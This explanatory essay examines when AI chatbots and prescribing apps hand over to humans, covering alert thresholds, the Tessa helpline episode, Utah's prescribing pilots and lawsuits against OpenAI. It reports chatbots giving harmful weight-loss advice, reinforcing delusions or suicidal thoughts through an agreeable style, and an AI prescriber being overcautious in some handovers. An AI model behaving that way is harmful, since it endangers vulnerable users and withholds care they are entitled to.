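Software should hand over to a person when someone may be in danger, when a case falls outside what the software can safely handle, or when the user asks. Danger is the hardest of these to recognise. It is rare, so a detector that finds most of the people at risk will also raise many false alarms. Even a correct alarm doesn't help unless someone answers it and can act on it.

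Having a specialist read every plan is expensive for Nadia's union. A backstop costs less because this person steps in only when the software or the user flags a problem.

### From a message to help

Suppose Nadia types late on a Sunday evening that she can't see a way forward. She probably means her job, but she could mean her life. Getting her the right help takes four steps:

1. The software detects a possible risk. It might search for particular phrases, or a language model might judge the whole conversation. Nadia can skip this step by pressing a button that asks for a person.
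2. It compares the risk with a threshold that the union chose in advance. Below the threshold, the conversation simply continues.
3. The software connects her with someone. This could be a counsellor who joins the chat, or only a telephone number on the screen. If the counsellor starts work at nine on Monday, an alert on Sunday evening achieves nothing until then.
4. That person acts. A trained listener can talk with her and help her plan the next few hours, and a clinician can also assess the danger and arrange urgent care.

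A handover can fail at each step. If the software recognises 90% of the people in danger, someone answers 80% of those alerts in time, and 75% of the people they reach accept help, then 54% of the people in danger get help. Raising detection to 99% would bring this to 59%. Answering every alert in time would instead bring it to 68%, so a service with a good detector may gain more from hiring staff for Sunday evenings than from improving the detector.

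Some handovers can follow fixed rules. Utah is testing an app that prescribes acne treatments. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app must either block patients who are pregnant or under 18 or pass them to a physician. Patients can also ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. Each handover costs the company money, which gives it a motive to hand over too few cases. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases.

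### Missed cases and false alarms

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions (cited in Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*). The figure comes from OpenAI's own detection software, so it may include false alarms and miss some cases. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would have about 150 such users. The table shows what would happen at three hypothetical thresholds if staff spent ten minutes on each alert.

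| Threshold | People in danger flagged | People in danger missed | Other people flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flags 60% of people in danger and 0.1% of others) | 90 | 60 | 100 | 47% | 32 hours |
| Medium (90% and 1%) | 135 | 15 | 1,000 | 12% | 189 hours |
| Low (98% and 5%) | 147 | 3 | 5,000 | 3% | 858 hours |

At the medium threshold, the software correctly classifies 99% of the people who are not in danger, yet seven out of eight alerts are false. This is because the safe group is so much larger that 1% of it outnumbers everyone in danger.

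Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 45 more people and takes about 3.5 staff hours for each, which few services would refuse. Lowering it from medium to low finds another 12 people but takes about 56 hours for each, and those hours might help more people if the service spent them answering existing alerts faster. False alarms can also do harm beyond taking up time. Someone who gets a crisis message after joking about dying of embarrassment may confide less in future, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to skim them.

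A service can avoid some of this by responding in stages. After a weak signal, the software could ask the user whether they are thinking of harming themselves, and alert a person if they say yes. Suppose that, at the medium threshold, 80% of the people in danger and 5% of the others say yes. Staff then get 158 alerts instead of 1,135, and about two thirds are real. But 27 people in danger have said no, perhaps for fear of what would happen if they said yes, so the software should still offer everyone who says no a person to talk to.

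Handover is easier when it is needed often. In Utah's first prescribing pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes state data showing that the AI recommended a refill in 72% of cases, and that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of these recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians judged this overcautious in 31% of their reviews.

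Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would pass on 280, of which about 193 needed a physician and 87 did not. It would also recommend about 22 refills that neither physician supported. Like the medium threshold above, it would catch about 90% of the cases that needed a physician. But 69% of its handovers would be justified, because more than a fifth of refill requests needed a physician, compared with 0.15% of chatbot users in the example.

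Requiring only one of two physicians to agree is a lenient standard. If each physician independently rejected 17% of the refills, both would reject only about 3%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Utah has begun an independent review.

### A helpline and a chatbot

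In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its helpline while promoting a chatbot. A few paid staff and about 200 volunteers had been answering nearly 70,000 people a year. In March, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, the charity told them the helpline would close at the start of June. It said more callers were in crisis, which exposed it to legal risk, and people were waiting too long for a reply. It planned to point people to online resources and to a chatbot called Tessa, which it said was not a replacement for the helpline.

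Researchers had designed Tessa to deliver a short, scripted course on body image. They tested it with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Six months later, those who used it were slightly less worried about their weight and shape than a waitlist group, by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is a reasonable result for a prevention course, but it does not show that Tessa could help people who already had an eating disorder, as many helpline callers did.

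A few days before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice of the kind that had contributed to her eating disorder, and the charity took the chatbot offline. The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to the scripted program. The charity said it had not agreed to this, but the company said the contract allowed it. Once the AI was added, the trial was no longer evidence about the product people were using.

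Even if Tessa had recognised every user in danger, the charity would soon have had no helpline staff to connect them to, only outside crisis services. The charity did have reason to worry about the helpline, because volunteers are not necessarily equipped for emergencies. But it could have kept a smaller human service behind the software. About 190 people a day contacted the helpline. If software had answered routine questions for, say, 70% of them, staff would have had 57 people a day left to help, and the charity could have paid for more training and shorter waits for them.

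### How often chatbots do harm

Choosing a sensible threshold for handing over to a person requires knowing how often chatbots harm people and how badly. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on possible harms to mental health, including wrong information, agreement with delusions or suicidal thoughts, emotional dependence and privacy breaches. They concluded that it was unclear how often such harms occur or how much they affect users.

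Of the 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written cases or invented messages, and only two examined conversations with real patients. In the tests, chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when a message mentioned suicide, but they sometimes judged cases to be more or less serious than professionals did. If software relied on these judgments to decide when to hand over to a person, it would raise false alarms and miss some serious cases. The tests may not reflect real use, though, because users may describe their problems less clearly than researchers do and may ignore bad replies. The one survey among the studies suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content.

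Of the 36 articles on emotional dependence, 19 measured chatbot use and mental health only once, so they cannot show which came first. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on a chatbot, but not the reverse. Distressed people seem to turn to chatbots, so some users would come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote. Counting deaths among users would therefore overstate the harm chatbots cause, but counting only cases that reach a newspaper or court would miss others.

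The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist and co-author of the review, said researchers have neither a list of the harms AI causes nor methods for measuring them. The companies could do much of this work because they have the conversations. Clinicians could read a random sample to estimate how often the software misses someone in danger.

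### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may decide what a chatbot company owes a user in danger before researchers have measured the risk. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe even though its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the complaints allege that ChatGPT's agreeable style leads people to trust it, so that it can reinforce dangerous beliefs, give harmful medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves.

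The states want financial penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT deals with young users. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. OpenAI also said it would work with states on realistic rules for the whole industry. No court has found the allegations to be true.

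The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which concerns what a company told its customers, so they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Bereaved families who sue for wrongful death have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is hard when the person was already very unwell and had other sources of distress.

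ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that plaintiffs in some private lawsuits want chatbots to end any conversation about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

Ending the conversation stops the chatbot from making things worse, but it could leave someone alone when they most need help, so the software should first connect them with a person. Alerting a contact could bring help from someone who knows the user and lives nearby. But at the medium threshold in the earlier example, seven out of eight alerted families would have been frightened for no reason. Some users would also hide their thoughts to avoid an alert, and for others the contact may be part of what is troubling them. Asking users in advance whether they want alerts, and whom to contact, would reduce these risks for adults.

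### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah is testing whether software that starts under close supervision can earn more independence. A state office can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time, and on 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using this arrangement to prescribe acne treatments. Its app scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. The physicians' role shrinks as more patients use it, according to the state office and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

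| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | They review prescriptions every week, after the app has sent them |
| After that | They check at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

For the first 100 patients, physicians can stop a wrong prescription before it goes out. After that, their reviews can reveal a pattern of mistakes but come too late to stop an individual prescription. Patients can reach a physician at any hour throughout.

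Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For any large number of cases n, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, so after 500 cases with no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, about 60 of every 10,000 people who used the app would get a wrong prescription.

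To move to the next stage, Nolla needs physicians to agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). An app with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach 95% in about 18% of samples of 100 prescriptions. Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate.

The app must also not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have passed to a physician. How strict this requirement is depends on how many such patients turn up. If 5 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The state can learn more by testing the app on invented patients, and it says that independent auditors will stress-test the safeguards. Nolla also says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

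The monthly checks find common mistakes well but often miss rare ones. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A random check of 100 would find no errors in about 37% of months, but in only 5% of three-month periods. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, the check has a 10% chance of including it each month. The state therefore also relies on reports of harm. Companies must report severe harm within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

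This arrangement makes sense for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be a poor one for drugs that can do lasting harm, because the first warning might be a seriously ill patient. The state says it requires more evidence when a mistake would be more harmful or harder to undo. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list of about 190: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines.

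The state also made Doctronic's test harder to pass. Originally, the whole programme could move on after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. If 250 error-free prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups, each would have only 25, and the true error rate in any one group could be as high as 11%. With 250 in a group, the limit is about 1.2%.

Doctors' organisations still objected to the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, checking for side effects and sometimes adjusting the dose. The state refused, noting that physicians were still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to unsupervised renewals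 unless independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Nolla met the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

The pilots measure agreement with physicians better than they measure benefit to patients. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The main hope is better access. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla charges about $5 a month for the app, plus the cost of medicine. To measure that benefit, Utah would need to compare the app's users with similar people who have to wait for an appointment or go without one.

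### What the law asks of the person

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own, and a professional must approve any treatment recommendation it drafts. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. A clinic in Illinois could probably use the Stockholm arrangement, in which a psychologist approved every AI reply, but not a chatbot like Kai, whose human team steps in only after an alert.

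Other states let the software talk to people but regulate what it does when someone is in danger. New York and California require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. A referral is a weak form of handover, since the user still has to make the call, but it is inexpensive and can work at any hour. Both states, like Utah in a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, also have rules about telling users that they are talking to software, though this does little for a user who is already in danger.

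| Approach | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Illinois: ban without a licensed professional | Delivers the therapy and approves AI recommendations |
| New York and California: procedure for danger | Works for an outside crisis service, which the user must contact |
| Utah: disclosure for mental health chatbots | Disclosure alone requires no person |
| Utah: staged prescribing pilots | Approves everything at first, then checks a sample |

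The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. It generally does not enforce those rules against low-risk products that promise only general wellness. Two similar chatbots can therefore face different rules if one claims to treat depression and the other to reduce stress. When the FDA's advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such product. The FDA also took no position on Utah's first AI prescribing pilot and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said the agency might defer to the state or might intervene later if it decided the software needed authorisation.

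### Whom a ban leaves without help

The argument for a ban is that people who seek therapy are often vulnerable and cannot easily judge its quality. A licensed therapist is trained, has a duty of care and can lose their licence. A cheap chatbot might also give health services an excuse to cut staff, much as the American charity offered software while closing its helpline.

The argument against a ban is that many people will not see a therapist instead. They may be on a waiting list, unable to pay or too ashamed to talk to a person, and a ban does not create more therapists. It also does not stop them from confiding in ordinary chatbots. In surveys cited by Diel and colleagues, between 24% and 49% of people who use language models use them for mental health. The Illinois law applies to services that offer therapy, so it could remove a specialised product with clinicians on call while people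 go on using a general chatbot that has none.

Suppose 10,000 people would have no other help, and a therapy app gives lasting relief to 500 of them but contributes to a crisis in five. A ban would prevent five crises but deprive 500 people of relief, so it is worthwhile only if a crisis is at least 100 times as bad as going without that relief. If good human backup would avert three of the crises anyway, a ban prevents only two, and a crisis must be at least 250 times as bad. These figures are invented, and without real ones no one can show that a ban does more good than harm. But a rule requiring companies to keep trained people on call, and to publish how many alerts they answer and how fast, would reduce the harm while keeping the app available, and would begin to provide the missing data.
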